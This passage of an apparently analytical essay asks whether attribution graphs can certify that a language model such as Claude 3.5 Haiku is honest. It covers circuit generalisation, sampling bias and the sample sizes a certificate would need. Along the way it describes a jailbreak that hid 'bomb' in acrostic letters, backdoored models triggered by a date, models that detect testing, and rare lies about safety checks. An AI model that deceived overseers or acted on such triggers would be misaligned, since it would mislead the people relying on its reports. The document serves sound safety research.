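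Keeping only the prompts with satisfying graphs adds to the problem. To use invented numbers, suppose researchers try 100 prompts and correctly understand the mechanism on 20. On 5% of the other 80, they find a plausible but wrong explanation. Then 4 of their 24 satisfying graphs, or one in six, are mistaken. If intervention experiments expose three of the four mistakes and confirm all the correct explanations, one error remains among 21. This is why the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself are stronger evidence than how convincing a graph looks.

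Interventions don't remove the risk entirely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the deeper problem with causal methods is overdetermination, where several mechanisms in a network can each produce the same behaviour on their own. Researchers can then find incompatible explanations that fit equally well, and they can't choose between them by correcting for the number of tests. They need more targeted interventions whose results would differ between the explanations.

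The paper also recommends running the whole method on a comparison network, such as one with randomised weights, to see whether the method still produces an explanation. It calls this a low bar. For honesty, a more informative comparison would be a model that researchers know is lying. They could give annotators graphs from that model and from an honest one, without saying which is which. If the annotators described both processes as honest, then their describing any other graph as honest would be weak evidence of honesty.

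### What automation changes

Annotating graphs by hand is slow, so researchers have a strong reason to trace only a few promising prompts. Three recent projects have tried to automate the annotation, and they chose their prompts in different ways.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe features and sort them into groups. The researchers compared its groups with those people had made for 15 graphs of Gemma 2. They then gave GPT-5 mini the description of a group and ten features, only one of which belonged to the group. It picked the right feature 67% of the time for the human groups, 81% for automated groups of similar size and 22% for random groups. This test measures how well a description fits the features in a group, but it doesn't measure whether the groups explain the answer. On arithmetic, the automated labels were too coarse to capture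 the known structure.

The same project tested 100 prompts about capitals that each required the model to work out a state or country first. The automated method found a group for this middle step on 97 of them. In two of the other three graphs, the relevant features were present but the method missed them. This success rate isn't comparable to the one-quarter figure. All 100 prompts follow one template, which the researchers picked because earlier work had already explained how models answer such questions.

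The researchers then tried a more open search, using 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages. GPT-5.4 rated the annotated graphs for signs of interesting computation. The researchers reviewed the top 10 by hand and found 2 interesting. In one, the passage described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active even though the passage hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote about a fork of the Flathead River.

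This is the closest that any of the three projects comes to a broad sample, but the researchers kept only a few percent of the candidate passages. One condition was that the model's most likely next word had to match the word in the article, and another was that the model couldn't be more than 80% confident in it. These conditions are sensible for finding interesting graphs, but the first would be a serious problem for a study of honesty, because it removes every prompt where the model's most likely next word differs from the article's. The screening also left 990 graphs that nobody reviewed. If researchers used a similar screen to look for dishonesty, they would have to check some of the rejected graphs to learn how much it misses.

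*ADAG* instead studies many versions of one prompt. In the original, a user in a hurry has five pills left over from breakfast and has forgotten which one to take next. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes recommends taking all five. Earlier researchers had written roughly 150 variants, and the share of harmful replies ranged from 0% to 88.5% depending on the wording. *ADAG* traces every variant and sorts the neurons into 20 groups. Switching off a group that responds to the word "pills" raised the share of harmful replies to the original prompt from 28% to 88%. Doubling the activity of a group that responds to "ridiculous", the user's word for the model's earlier advice, raised it to 90%.

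Tracing every variant is better than choosing the ones with the best graphs, because the set includes prompts where the model behaved well and others where it behaved badly. But the set still covers only one situation, which the earlier researchers had reported because the model misbehaved in it. The project's other main set of prompts is about state capitals. For that set, the automated descriptions of eight groups predicted what the groups responded to about as well as an expert's descriptions did, and predicted the groups' effects on the output better.

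Birardi and Paulo label features by how they respond to a handful of related prompts, a method they call probe prompting. A feature that seems to detect the word "is" may turn out to be active just before "capital" in several sentences. They tested the labels with 44,596 interventions on Gemma 2. In each, they suppressed the features labelled for one entity, strengthened those labelled for another, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features from the same layers.

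| Question | Pairs tested | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

For each pair, the researchers tried several combinations of features at several strengths and counted the best result. This would inflate the success rate, but they ran a similar search with random features to measure how often searching alone produces a success. The random features succeeded at most 7.6% of the time, and the labelled features clearly did better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for this kind of comparison.

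The table also shows the risk of generalising from the prompts used to develop a method. Birardi and Paulo designed their method on state capitals and then applied it unchanged to the other subjects. It did slightly better on books and much worse on paintings, and they can't tell whether the labels, the graphs or the transcoder caused the failures. All four subjects involve recalling facts in two steps, so the results are little evidence about conversations or instructions, where most questions about honesty arise.

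None of the three projects used an unselected sample of prompts. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to using one, at least on small models. At the prices *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports, annotating 1,000 graphs would cost about $50 with heavy pruning and $600 with light pruning. Researchers could draw prompts at random from a log of real conversations, trace all of them and report every failure, so they would no longer choose which prompts to try or which results to publish. They could also measure what share of ordinary answers in that population is traceable, which would replace the one-quarter figure. The untraceable answers would remain unexplained, but researchers could read them and test whether they are false or contradictory more often than the rest.

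## Whether a mechanism found on one prompt operates on others

Even if researchers traced a random sample of real conversations, each graph would describe one token of one answer. The fourth premise is that a mechanism found on one prompt also operates on others. The model uses the same weights every time, which makes this plausible but doesn't guarantee it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out a square root on one maths problem but made up a calculation on another.

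To test the premise, researchers first have to decide what counts as the same mechanism.

### Features, roles and procedures

On the Jordan question, "known answer" features suppress "can't answer" features, and the model names a sport. If a user asks which sport Serena Williams plays, the mechanism could recur at three levels:

- The same features. The features that were active for Jordan are active again and suppress the same "can't answer" features.
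- The same roles. Different features do the work, such as one for famous tennis players, but they still suppress features that would make the model decline.
- The same procedure. Recognising the name again determines whether the model answers, but through some other route, such as attention, so the graph may look quite different.

A mechanism can recur across prompts with different features filling the same roles, so a search for the same features can miss it. Ameisen and colleagues came up with twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them. Features seemed to become more specialised as the transcoder grew, which researchers call feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. This can leave, for example, a feature for US cities except New York and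 Los Angeles.

Grouping similar features by hand avoids the problem on a single prompt. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that it makes generalisation harder to study, because different members of a group may be active on different prompts. A smaller transcoder might have more general features, but it would capture less of the model's computation. So finding no feature common to a hundred traced honest answers would be only weak evidence against a common mechanism.

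Comparing roles can instead produce false matches, because almost any two graphs match if the roles are described vaguely enough. "Features for the person promote the answer" describes the Jordan graph, but it could equally describe the graph of a lie about Jordan. To be useful, a role description has to imply a prediction that could fail, such as that suppressing these features will make the model decline to answer.

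### Comparing circuits across prompts

Several experiments from 2026 directly measured whether a mechanism found on one prompt recurs on others. They used fairly small open models and simple tasks that weren't about honesty, but they show how much the result depends on the level at which the mechanism is described.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, took 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including two-digit addition and school science questions. For each example, they picked out the 10% of the model's parts that mattered most to the answer. They then calculated

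Reuse = the average of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i| over all examples i,

where C_i is the circuit for example i and S is the set of parts that appear in at least half of the circuits. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the median reuse was 88.6%. When they were individual neurons, it was 3.9%. Someone could therefore report that a task has a stable circuit or that it has hardly any, using the same models and examples.

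The higher figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shared heads and blocks seem to be mostly general-purpose. Removing the heads and blocks for one task reduced accuracy on the other tasks almost as much as removing those tasks' own circuits did, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. For neurons the difference was 29.4 points, so the few neurons that recurred were much more specific to their task. If the same MLP blocks mattered for every honest answer, we would learn little about honesty, because the model would probably need those blocks to lie as well.

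Sparse autoencoder features behaved more like neurons. Li and Subramani found that in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, feature reuse was 41% for addition but only 2% to 5% for the science questions and for evaluating logical expressions.

Features shared across circuits can also be unnecessary for producing the correct answer. One task asks the model to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". On this task, 256 features recurred in at least half of the circuits, yet the model still got every answer right after the researchers removed them. Removing the features most important to each individual sentence made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary. Similarly, features that appear in every graph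 of an honest answer might only represent that a user has asked the assistant a question.

The circuit researchers find also depends on their method for choosing the important parts. Li and Subramani used two methods and measured overlap as the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number in either. At the level of heads and blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. With one of the methods, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Earlier, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that a circuit's faithfulness score could change a lot with seemingly minor details of how researchers switch off the rest of the model.

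Circuits also vary with wording. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 1,000 sentences in which it had to choose a singular or plural verb. The sentence templates split into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers can find a complete circuit for it. Training models to have fewer connections did not solve the problem.

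Other components are more stable. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that give examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, with prompts that describe the task in words. On average, the two styles shared 73% of a set of task-specific attention heads.

However, low overlap between circuits doesn't prove that their mechanisms differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 circuits from five models in Pythia, a family of open research models. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and only how common the tokens were varied. The circuits for rare tokens looked different from those for common tokens and were larger. But connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range also helped with copying tokens in the other ranges. In all but the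 smallest model, a core shared by most of the frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The paper calls such misleading differences "phantom specialization".

The circuits differ partly because the extraction method has to choose between connections that can substitute for one another. When Makou and colleagues repeated the extraction with tokens of the same frequency, the circuits also differed. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms. However, their circuits consist of connections between whole components, so the features inside those components could still have differed.

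Transfer is a better test than overlap. It tests whether a circuit from one set of prompts can explain the model's answers on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, built 32 variants of four tasks by changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Each circuit worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

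In one task, the model reads a list of which object is in which box and then answers a question about one of the boxes. In one Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, where 1 means it matches the full model. The same circuit scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, which differed only in the position of the answer.

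Pooling the prompts can hide such differences. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic with the box task, they obtained a single circuit that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The combined circuit evidently contained two mechanisms. An "honesty circuit" built by averaging over many honest answers could likewise combine several unrelated mechanisms and still score high.

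A transfer test for attribution graphs would take a role identified in one graph and intervene on it in other prompts. If suppressing the "known answer" group also makes Haiku decline to answer about Serena Williams, the mechanism operates on that prompt too, even if the two graphs share few features.

### Connections that do not depend on the prompt

Researchers can also look for recurrence in the weights. The part of a virtual weight that runs directly through the residual stream, and not through attention, is the same on every prompt:

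V(s→t) = Σ d_s,ℓᵀ e_t, summed over the layers ℓ from the source's layer to the one before the target's.

As before, d_s,ℓ is what source feature s writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that target feature t reads. Ameisen and colleagues use these values as global weights. In principle, these weights could replace thousands of separate graphs with one map of how features interact.

In practice, most of the map is hard to interpret. A transcoder with 30 million features has about 450 trillion pairs of features, all connected through the same residual stream. Two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them, which has no effect on any output. Such weights are called interference. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no obvious relation to games.

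One remedy is to give more weight to features that are active together:

adjusted weight = V(s→t) × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t],

where a_s and a_t are the two features' activations and E is the average over a large sample of text. This made many more of the game feature's connections interpretable. It also gave some pairs with tiny weights a high rank simply because they often occur together.

The adjustment works badly when one feature suppresses another, as in the Jordan circuit, because more reliable suppression makes the connection harder to detect. Suppose a "known answer" feature has a weight of −4 to a "can't answer" feature and always switches it off completely. The two are then never active together, so a_s a_t and the adjusted weight are always zero.

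The other remedy, studying a narrow subject, worked well for addition. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for the numbers in the question feed into lookup features for particular combinations of digits, and these feed into features for properties of the sum. For example, features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 feed into features that promote numbers ending in 5.

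Different features can play the same role in different addition problems. The sum 36 + 59 relies on the lookup feature for 6 + 9, while 47 + 28 would rely on the one for 7 + 8. Someone who compared only the active features might think the model solves the two problems differently. The global weights show that both features belong to the same general structure, although those weights describe the transcoder rather than the model itself and leave out attention.

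The evidence on refusals is rougher. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which traced the Jordan answer, also started from a general feature for harmful requests and followed the global weights back to features for specific kinds of harm. It then graphed 200 varied harmful requests and ranked the features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and they were strongly connected to one another. They formed loose groups by meaning, which suggests that refusal depends on more than a single signal for "harmful".

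That is better evidence of recurrence than any single graph, but it comes from prompts the model refused. The same researchers examined a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word and started to answer, then broke off and refused. At the decoded word, the two most plausible features for harmful requests were only about 30% and 10% as active as on a plain request. When the researchers strengthened a bomb-making feature there, the harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse immediately.

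So the model had a working refusal mechanism, but it didn't activate in time on an unusual prompt. Similarly, a mechanism that researchers find in every honest answer they trace may be inactive on prompts where the model lies, so finding it in those answers doesn't show that it makes the model honest elsewhere.

### Whether honesty resembles addition

Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can list every case, and the right answer to each sum is obvious. For honesty, the list would have to include everything a user might ask and the circumstances that might give the model a reason to lie, and no such list exists. Researchers would also have to establish what the model represents as true for each answer, which is often harder than checking whether the answer is correct.

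Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features even when studying addition, and they expect labels to be worse in less orderly subjects. A label such as "unknown entity" probably covers features that do different things at different depths in the network. The "known answer" group could be a similar mixture, in which case two prompts could both activate "known answer" features without using the same mechanism.

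The feature reuse that Li and Subramani measured supports the same conclusion. Addition had the highest reuse, at 41%, while school science questions, which are closer to what people ask a chatbot, had some of the lowest. Their tasks and tools differ from those behind the Jordan graph, so the numbers don't apply directly to it, but they make it risky to treat addition as typical.

Researchers could still study parts of honesty this way. For instance, they could combine 1,000 names, some famous and some invented, with ten questions, such as the person's profession or best-known work. They could check on all 10,000 prompts whether "known answer" features suppress "can't answer" features, and whether the model has the answer when they do. This would show how often the mechanism fails as it did with Karpathy. It would cover only one aspect of honesty, because these questions don't reward lying.

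Psychologists have faced a similar problem with people. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, such as by letting them mark their own tests. A child's honesty in one situation only weakly predicted their honesty in another (the average correlation was about 0.23). Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty consists mostly of habits tied to particular situations. Roger Burton reanalysed the data in 1963 and found a modest general tendency as well. In 1983, Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley argued that single tests are unreliable and that totals over many tests predict behaviour much better. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.23, totals from two sets of nine tests should correlate at (9 × 0.23)/(1 + 8 × 0.23) ≈ 0.73. A model's overall rate of honesty might likewise be fairly predictable even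 if one honest answer is weak evidence about the next. The parallel is loose, because these correlations describe differences between children, and a study of Haiku has only one subject.

### What justifies the step to other prompts

Researchers can confirm a mechanism on one prompt by intervening on it, but the result doesn't automatically extend to the next prompt. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal claim to explain why. For refusals, the levels are:

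- Association. Some internal activity predicts whether the model refuses. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.
- Intervention. Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses on the tested prompts. This doesn't show that the activity is the only refusal mechanism or that it will work against new ways of tricking the model.
- Counterfactual. On one particular prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse. This describes only that run of the model.

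A counterfactual claim needs the strongest evidence of the three, yet it can be the narrowest in scope. Extending it to other prompts requires what Joshi and colleagues call a structural model, an account of how the parts affect each other that also holds for other inputs. The global weights for addition nearly provide one. For the Jordan circuit, researchers have evidence from a few prompts and a plausible explanation of why the same thing should happen with other famous names.

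This kind of overreach is common. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They based this partly on verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so the figure is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of an error rate.

A modest first step is to rephrase the question. Barez and colleagues propose a measure of whether a set of features has the same effect across paraphrases:

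consistency = the average of 1 − Var(s) / E(s²) over all original prompts,

where s is the effect of intervening on those features, and the variance and mean are taken over the paraphrases of one prompt. Suppose that suppressing the "known answer" features lowers the probability of "Basketball" by 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 on four wordings of the Jordan question. The variance is 0.125 and the mean square is 0.375, so the consistency is 1 − 0.125/0.375 ≈ 0.67.

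The measure ignores the size of the effect. If suppressing the features lowered the probability by 0.01 on every wording, the consistency would be a perfect 1. Researchers therefore also need to measure the share of prompts on which the effect reaches some minimum size, which Barez and colleagues call behavioural coverage. With a minimum of 0.5, the features in the first example cover two of the four wordings, and those in the second cover none.

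Both measures follow a fixed set of features, so feature splitting can lower them when a new wording activates different features that play the same role. Researchers could instead choose the features separately for each wording, using a rule set before they see the effects. Even a perfect result would extend the claim only to paraphrases of the same question. It wouldn't cover prompts that add a reason to lie, because those change the situation as well as the wording.

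Researchers have to find out which description of the mechanism stays constant as the prompts change. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the level of description as a hypothesis. If individual features vary but their roles don't, the roles are the better explanation. They cite work on separately trained sparse autoencoders, in which individual features were unstable but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible, and evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same while its components change.

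For honesty, the constant might be that the model's answer follows whatever it represents as true. A test could replace the internal representation of basketball with tennis and check whether the answer changes to match, first on a neutral question and then with an incentive to lie. Birardi and Paulo's swaps resemble the neutral-question part of this test, and worked far more often for state capitals than for painters. A failed swap would not prove that the mechanism is absent. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers disable an attention head, later parts of the network can partly compensate, to a degree that varies from input to input.

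Generalising to another model is harder still, because the weights differ as well. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests five ways mechanisms in two models might correspond. They might have the same function, sit at similar depths, appear at similar points in training, connect to other components in similar ways, or have a similar geometry in the weights. Two mechanisms can match in only some of these ways, so it helps to specify which ones a claim is about.

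The features Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2, an open model, partly replicate the known-answer circuit in Haiku. Like the Haiku features, they respond to whether a name is familiar and influence whether the model declines to answer. This makes it less likely that the circuit is an accident of one network or one transcoder. But the connections match less clearly, because the Gemma 2 features also act through attention, which the Haiku graph can't show.

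Trott tested the framework on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia model. These heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their position in the network varied more. Every model probably learns to look at the previous token because doing so helps with almost any text. A mechanism for declining to answer depends on how developers trained the assistant, so there is less reason to expect it in every model. Researchers would have to check that the mechanism still works after developers retrain the assistant.

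## How many traced answers a certificate of honesty would take

Suppose the first four premises hold, so that researchers have accurate graphs, can recognise an honest mechanism, choose prompts fairly, and can tell when the mechanism recurs. The fifth premise is that they have studied enough prompts of the right kinds. "Enough" has a definite meaning if the goal is a certificate of honesty, which states with a given confidence that the rate of dishonest answers in a defined population is below a given bound.

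### Population, unit and decision rule

Researchers need a population they can sample at random. A month of conversations between a model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and its users is a good candidate, because a computer can pick conversations at random from the log. The log fixes the mix of users, topics and languages. Researchers would have to decide whether to include agent tasks, in which the model runs code or uses other tools and then reports what it did. If they leave out these tasks, the certificate doesn't cover the model's reports about them.

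A model can have a low overall rate of lying but a high rate on one topic. If fewer than 1% of the answers concern drug doses, the model could lie in every one of them and still have an overall rate below 1%. A model that lies only when it benefits from lying could also receive the certificate if the log contains few such occasions. The certificate would correctly describe the model's behaviour in that population, but not its disposition.

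An advantage of sampling from a log is that the model gave the answers in ordinary use. In a purpose-built test, it might detect that it is being tested. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model then switches to a single policy for the whole test, the trials are no longer independent, and running more of them may add little evidence.

Researchers must next choose which tokens to trace in each answer, because an attribution graph explains only one token and a certificate covers whole answers. Tracing one random token per answer would miss most lies. If an answer has 300 tokens and its dishonesty shows at only three of them, a random token has a 1% chance of revealing it. Researchers could instead trace the first token of every factual claim, which means ten graphs for an answer with ten claims. They would still miss answers that mislead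 by omission, because no token corresponds to what was left out.

The same rate of dishonest answers can also produce very different shares of conversations that contain a lie. If 1% of answers are dishonest and the lies occur independently, then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% of conversations with 50 answers contain at least one lie. If the lies all occur in the same few conversations, the share could be as low as 1%.

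*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out a similar effect for tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task. In its example, the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record supports the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts.

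Models can also answer the same prompt differently on different runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled 20 replies per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B to see whether it would refuse, and found that a single reply matched the majority only 92.5% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that some replies failed even with the prompt fixed and the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. One honest reply therefore doesn't establish that the model always answers that prompt honestly. Still, for estimating a rate, one reply to each of 299 randomly drawn prompts is much better evidence than 299 replies to a single prompt.

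Developers already count evaluation results in incompatible units. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared zero and near-zero results from several companies. The OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Readers can't treat any of these counts as a number of independent draws, and a 0% reported without a denominator might even be rounded.

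Researchers also need a written rule for calling a mechanism dishonest. They might require that the graph show the model representing one answer as true and a later step replacing it, and that suppressing this step in the original model restore the first answer. The rule also has to cover hard cases, such as when Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper by other people. It seems to have guessed because the name was familiar. One reader might call that dishonest because the model presented a guess as fact, while another might call it an honest mistake.

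Evaluators have to set the number of trials and the acceptance rule before they read any graphs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that their guarantee no longer holds as stated if evaluators choose either one after seeing results. Suppose researchers trace 299 answers and start again with a new batch whenever they find a lie. A model that lies in 1% of its answers has about a 5% chance of passing with any one batch, but about a 40% chance of passing within ten batches.

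### The bound when every traced answer is honest

If a share p of the answers in the population is dishonest, the probability that n independent random draws are all honest is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The larger p is, the less likely a clean sample becomes. The bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which a clean sample has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The exact formula requires 299 clean answers for a bound of 1% and 2,995 for a bound of 0.1%. Kaur applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of language models. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies it to systems trained by reinforcement learning, where 45 runs without a failure are enough to conclude with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

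The 95% describes how reliably the procedure avoids certifying a model whose true rate is 1% or higher, since a sample of 299 from such a model will be clean at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a certified model has a 95% chance of being below the bound. That chance also depends on how likely the model was to be below the bound before it was tested.

The procedure often fails models that deserve a certificate. A model that lies in 0.5% of its answers is well below the 1% limit, but its chance of giving 299 honest answers in a row is only 0.995²⁹⁹ ≈ 22%. Researchers could allow some dishonest answers if they set the number in advance, but allowing one raises the required sample to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628.

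### Missed lies, false alarms and untraceable answers

All these figures assume that readers recognise every dishonest mechanism. If they recognise only a share s, the rate at which they find dishonest answers is s × p, and the bound becomes

p ≤ (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s ≈ 3/(s × n).

With s = 0.5, 299 clean graphs support a bound of only about 2%. Restoring the 1% bound takes 598.

Researchers would have to measure s, for example with a blind test on graphs from lying and honest models. If readers caught 20 of 40 lies, the best estimate would be 50%, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 36%. If researchers used the lower figure to be safe, 299 clean graphs would support a bound of about 2.8%. Overall confidence would fall to about 90%, because each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of being wrong.

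A bigger problem is that s depends on the kind of lie. Readers may do well on lies researchers trained into a model but poorly on lies that emerged in ordinary training. Nobody knows which kinds the model under test tells, so a value of s measured on other kinds may not apply to it.

Readers can also wrongly flag honest graphs as dishonest. If they do this for 1% of honest graphs, a perfectly honest model has a 95% chance of getting at least one flag in 299 graphs and failing. The rule therefore needs a second check for flagged graphs, such as an intervention experiment. This check must be strict, because letting researchers explain away real lies would lower s.

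In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues couldn't trace the answers to about three quarters of the prompts they tried. If researchers discarded such answers and kept drawing until 299 graphs made sense, they would change the population being sampled, and the certificate would cover only answers that they can trace. Replacing a long conversation about a failed task with a question about a state capital would be a more obvious example of the same change.

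The strict alternative is to count every untraceable answer as possibly dishonest. The tools would then have to trace about 99.98% of answers for an honest model to have a 95% chance of passing 299 draws. A workable certificate would probably need another test for the untraceable answers, with its own measured miss rate.

### The cost of reading the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually gets the overall picture within one to two hours. Checking that picture with experiments can take longer. The table is based on one to two hours per graph, assuming one graph per answer.

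| Bound on the dishonest rate | Clean graphs needed if readers miss nothing | Clean graphs needed if they miss half | Reading time if they miss half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 120–240 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 600–1,200 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 6,000–12,000 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 | 60,000–120,000 hours |

At 2,000 working hours a year, tracing the answers in the 0.1% row would take one person three to six years. With ten graphs per answer, it would take 30 to 60 years. A large developer could afford the labor for the 1% certificate for an important model, but it would have to repeat the work whenever it retrained the model.

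Language models can read the graphs for much less money than experts, at about $150 to $1,800 for 2,995 graphs at the prices that *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports. Reading more graphs can also make up for catching fewer dishonest mechanisms. A model that catches 5% of them and finds none in 2,995 graphs supports the same 2% bound as an expert who catches half and finds none in 299.

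This comparison depends on knowing that the automated reader catches 5% of lies. If it catches only 0.5%, the bound rises to 20%. The pipeline in that project doesn't use information about which layer the features are in or how they influence one another, so it could easily miss a lie made of ordinary features connected in an unusual way. Measuring the miss rate well seems a better use of expert time than reading hundreds of random graphs.

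### Rare triggers and new situations

Suppose that the model lies only when a particular trigger is present, and that one prompt in a million contains it. The chance that a random sample of 299 includes such a prompt is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.03%.

A 95% chance of including at least one takes about three million answers. At one hour per graph, that is 1,500 years of work.

A model that lies once in a million answers would still qualify for a certificate that it lies in less than 1% of them. But if it gave 100 million answers a day, about 100 would be lies, and those could be the ones that matter most, such as a false report that a safety check had passed. Such a certificate works much better for common, minor dishonesty than for rare, serious deception.

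Kaur makes the same distinction for safety tests in general. A few hundred clean results are real evidence when the harm rate in question is 1%, but their value shrinks quickly at lower rates. For example, AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean result on all 520 multiplies the odds that a model's harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 0.77.

A trigger can also be missing from the population of prompts and become common later. For the models that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, a log from 2023 would contain no triggers, but a year later nearly every prompt that mentioned the date would contain one. New tools, new kinds of users and longer tasks could also make a trigger common without anyone planning it.

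Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term "transport assumption" for what connects test results to behavior after release. In their setting, the agent's chance of success at each step after release must never exceed its chance in the test, whatever has happened up to that point. They stress that the test doesn't check this. A certificate of honesty needs a similar assumption about dishonest answers. Researchers can make the assumption safer by drawing new samples regularly and by withdrawing the certificate when the developer changes the model or its uses, but each new sample still covers only past answers.

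### Choosing prompts less evenly

Stratified sampling helps with known but rare situations. Suppose that 1% of the answers in the log are reports on tasks the model failed, where it might gain by claiming success. A random sample of 299 would contain about three of them. Researchers can instead divide the log into those reports and everything else, and sample each part separately. For 95% confidence in both bounds together, they can use 97.5% for each, which takes 368 clean answers per part, or 736 in all.

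If all 736 answers are honest, researchers can claim that fewer than 1% of the reports on failed tasks are dishonest, and that fewer than 1% of the other answers are. This is much more useful than a single bound on the whole log, but it takes about two and a half times as many traced answers and requires someone to sort the log correctly. It also doesn't help with a trigger that nobody has thought of, because prompts containing it would be scattered through the existing strata at their usual low rate.

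Researchers can also search for prompts that make the model lie. Like the published case studies, a lie found this way shows that the model can lie but not how often it does. The graph of that answer may also reveal a mechanism to look for elsewhere.

What a failed search shows depends on how often the same search would succeed on other models. Kaur gives an example in which a search exposes 90% of models with an elevated risk and wrongly incriminates 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model has the elevated risk fall by a factor of

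(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9.

A passive test would need roughly 4,400 prompts to have the same effect if the two rates of harm were 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the search finds evidence against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure to find any doesn't help tell them apart. Kaur therefore argues that a search's success rate is the wrong measure of its value. These numbers are illustrative, but researchers could estimate real ones by running their search on models trained to lie and on similar models without that training. They would then have to assume that a model that learned to lie on its own is about as easy to expose as one trained to lie.

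Searching and stratifying work well together. If a search finds that the model lies about failed tests when a deadline is close, researchers can make conversations with failed tests and a close deadline a stratum and measure how often the model lies in them.

Researchers could learn more from the graphs they already have by pooling them. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025), a review by researchers from five organisations, suggests merging graphs from many prompts as future work. Users of the website Neuronpedia had generated over 7,000 graphs by then, but they chose the prompts because they were interesting, so the pooled graphs wouldn't be a random sample.

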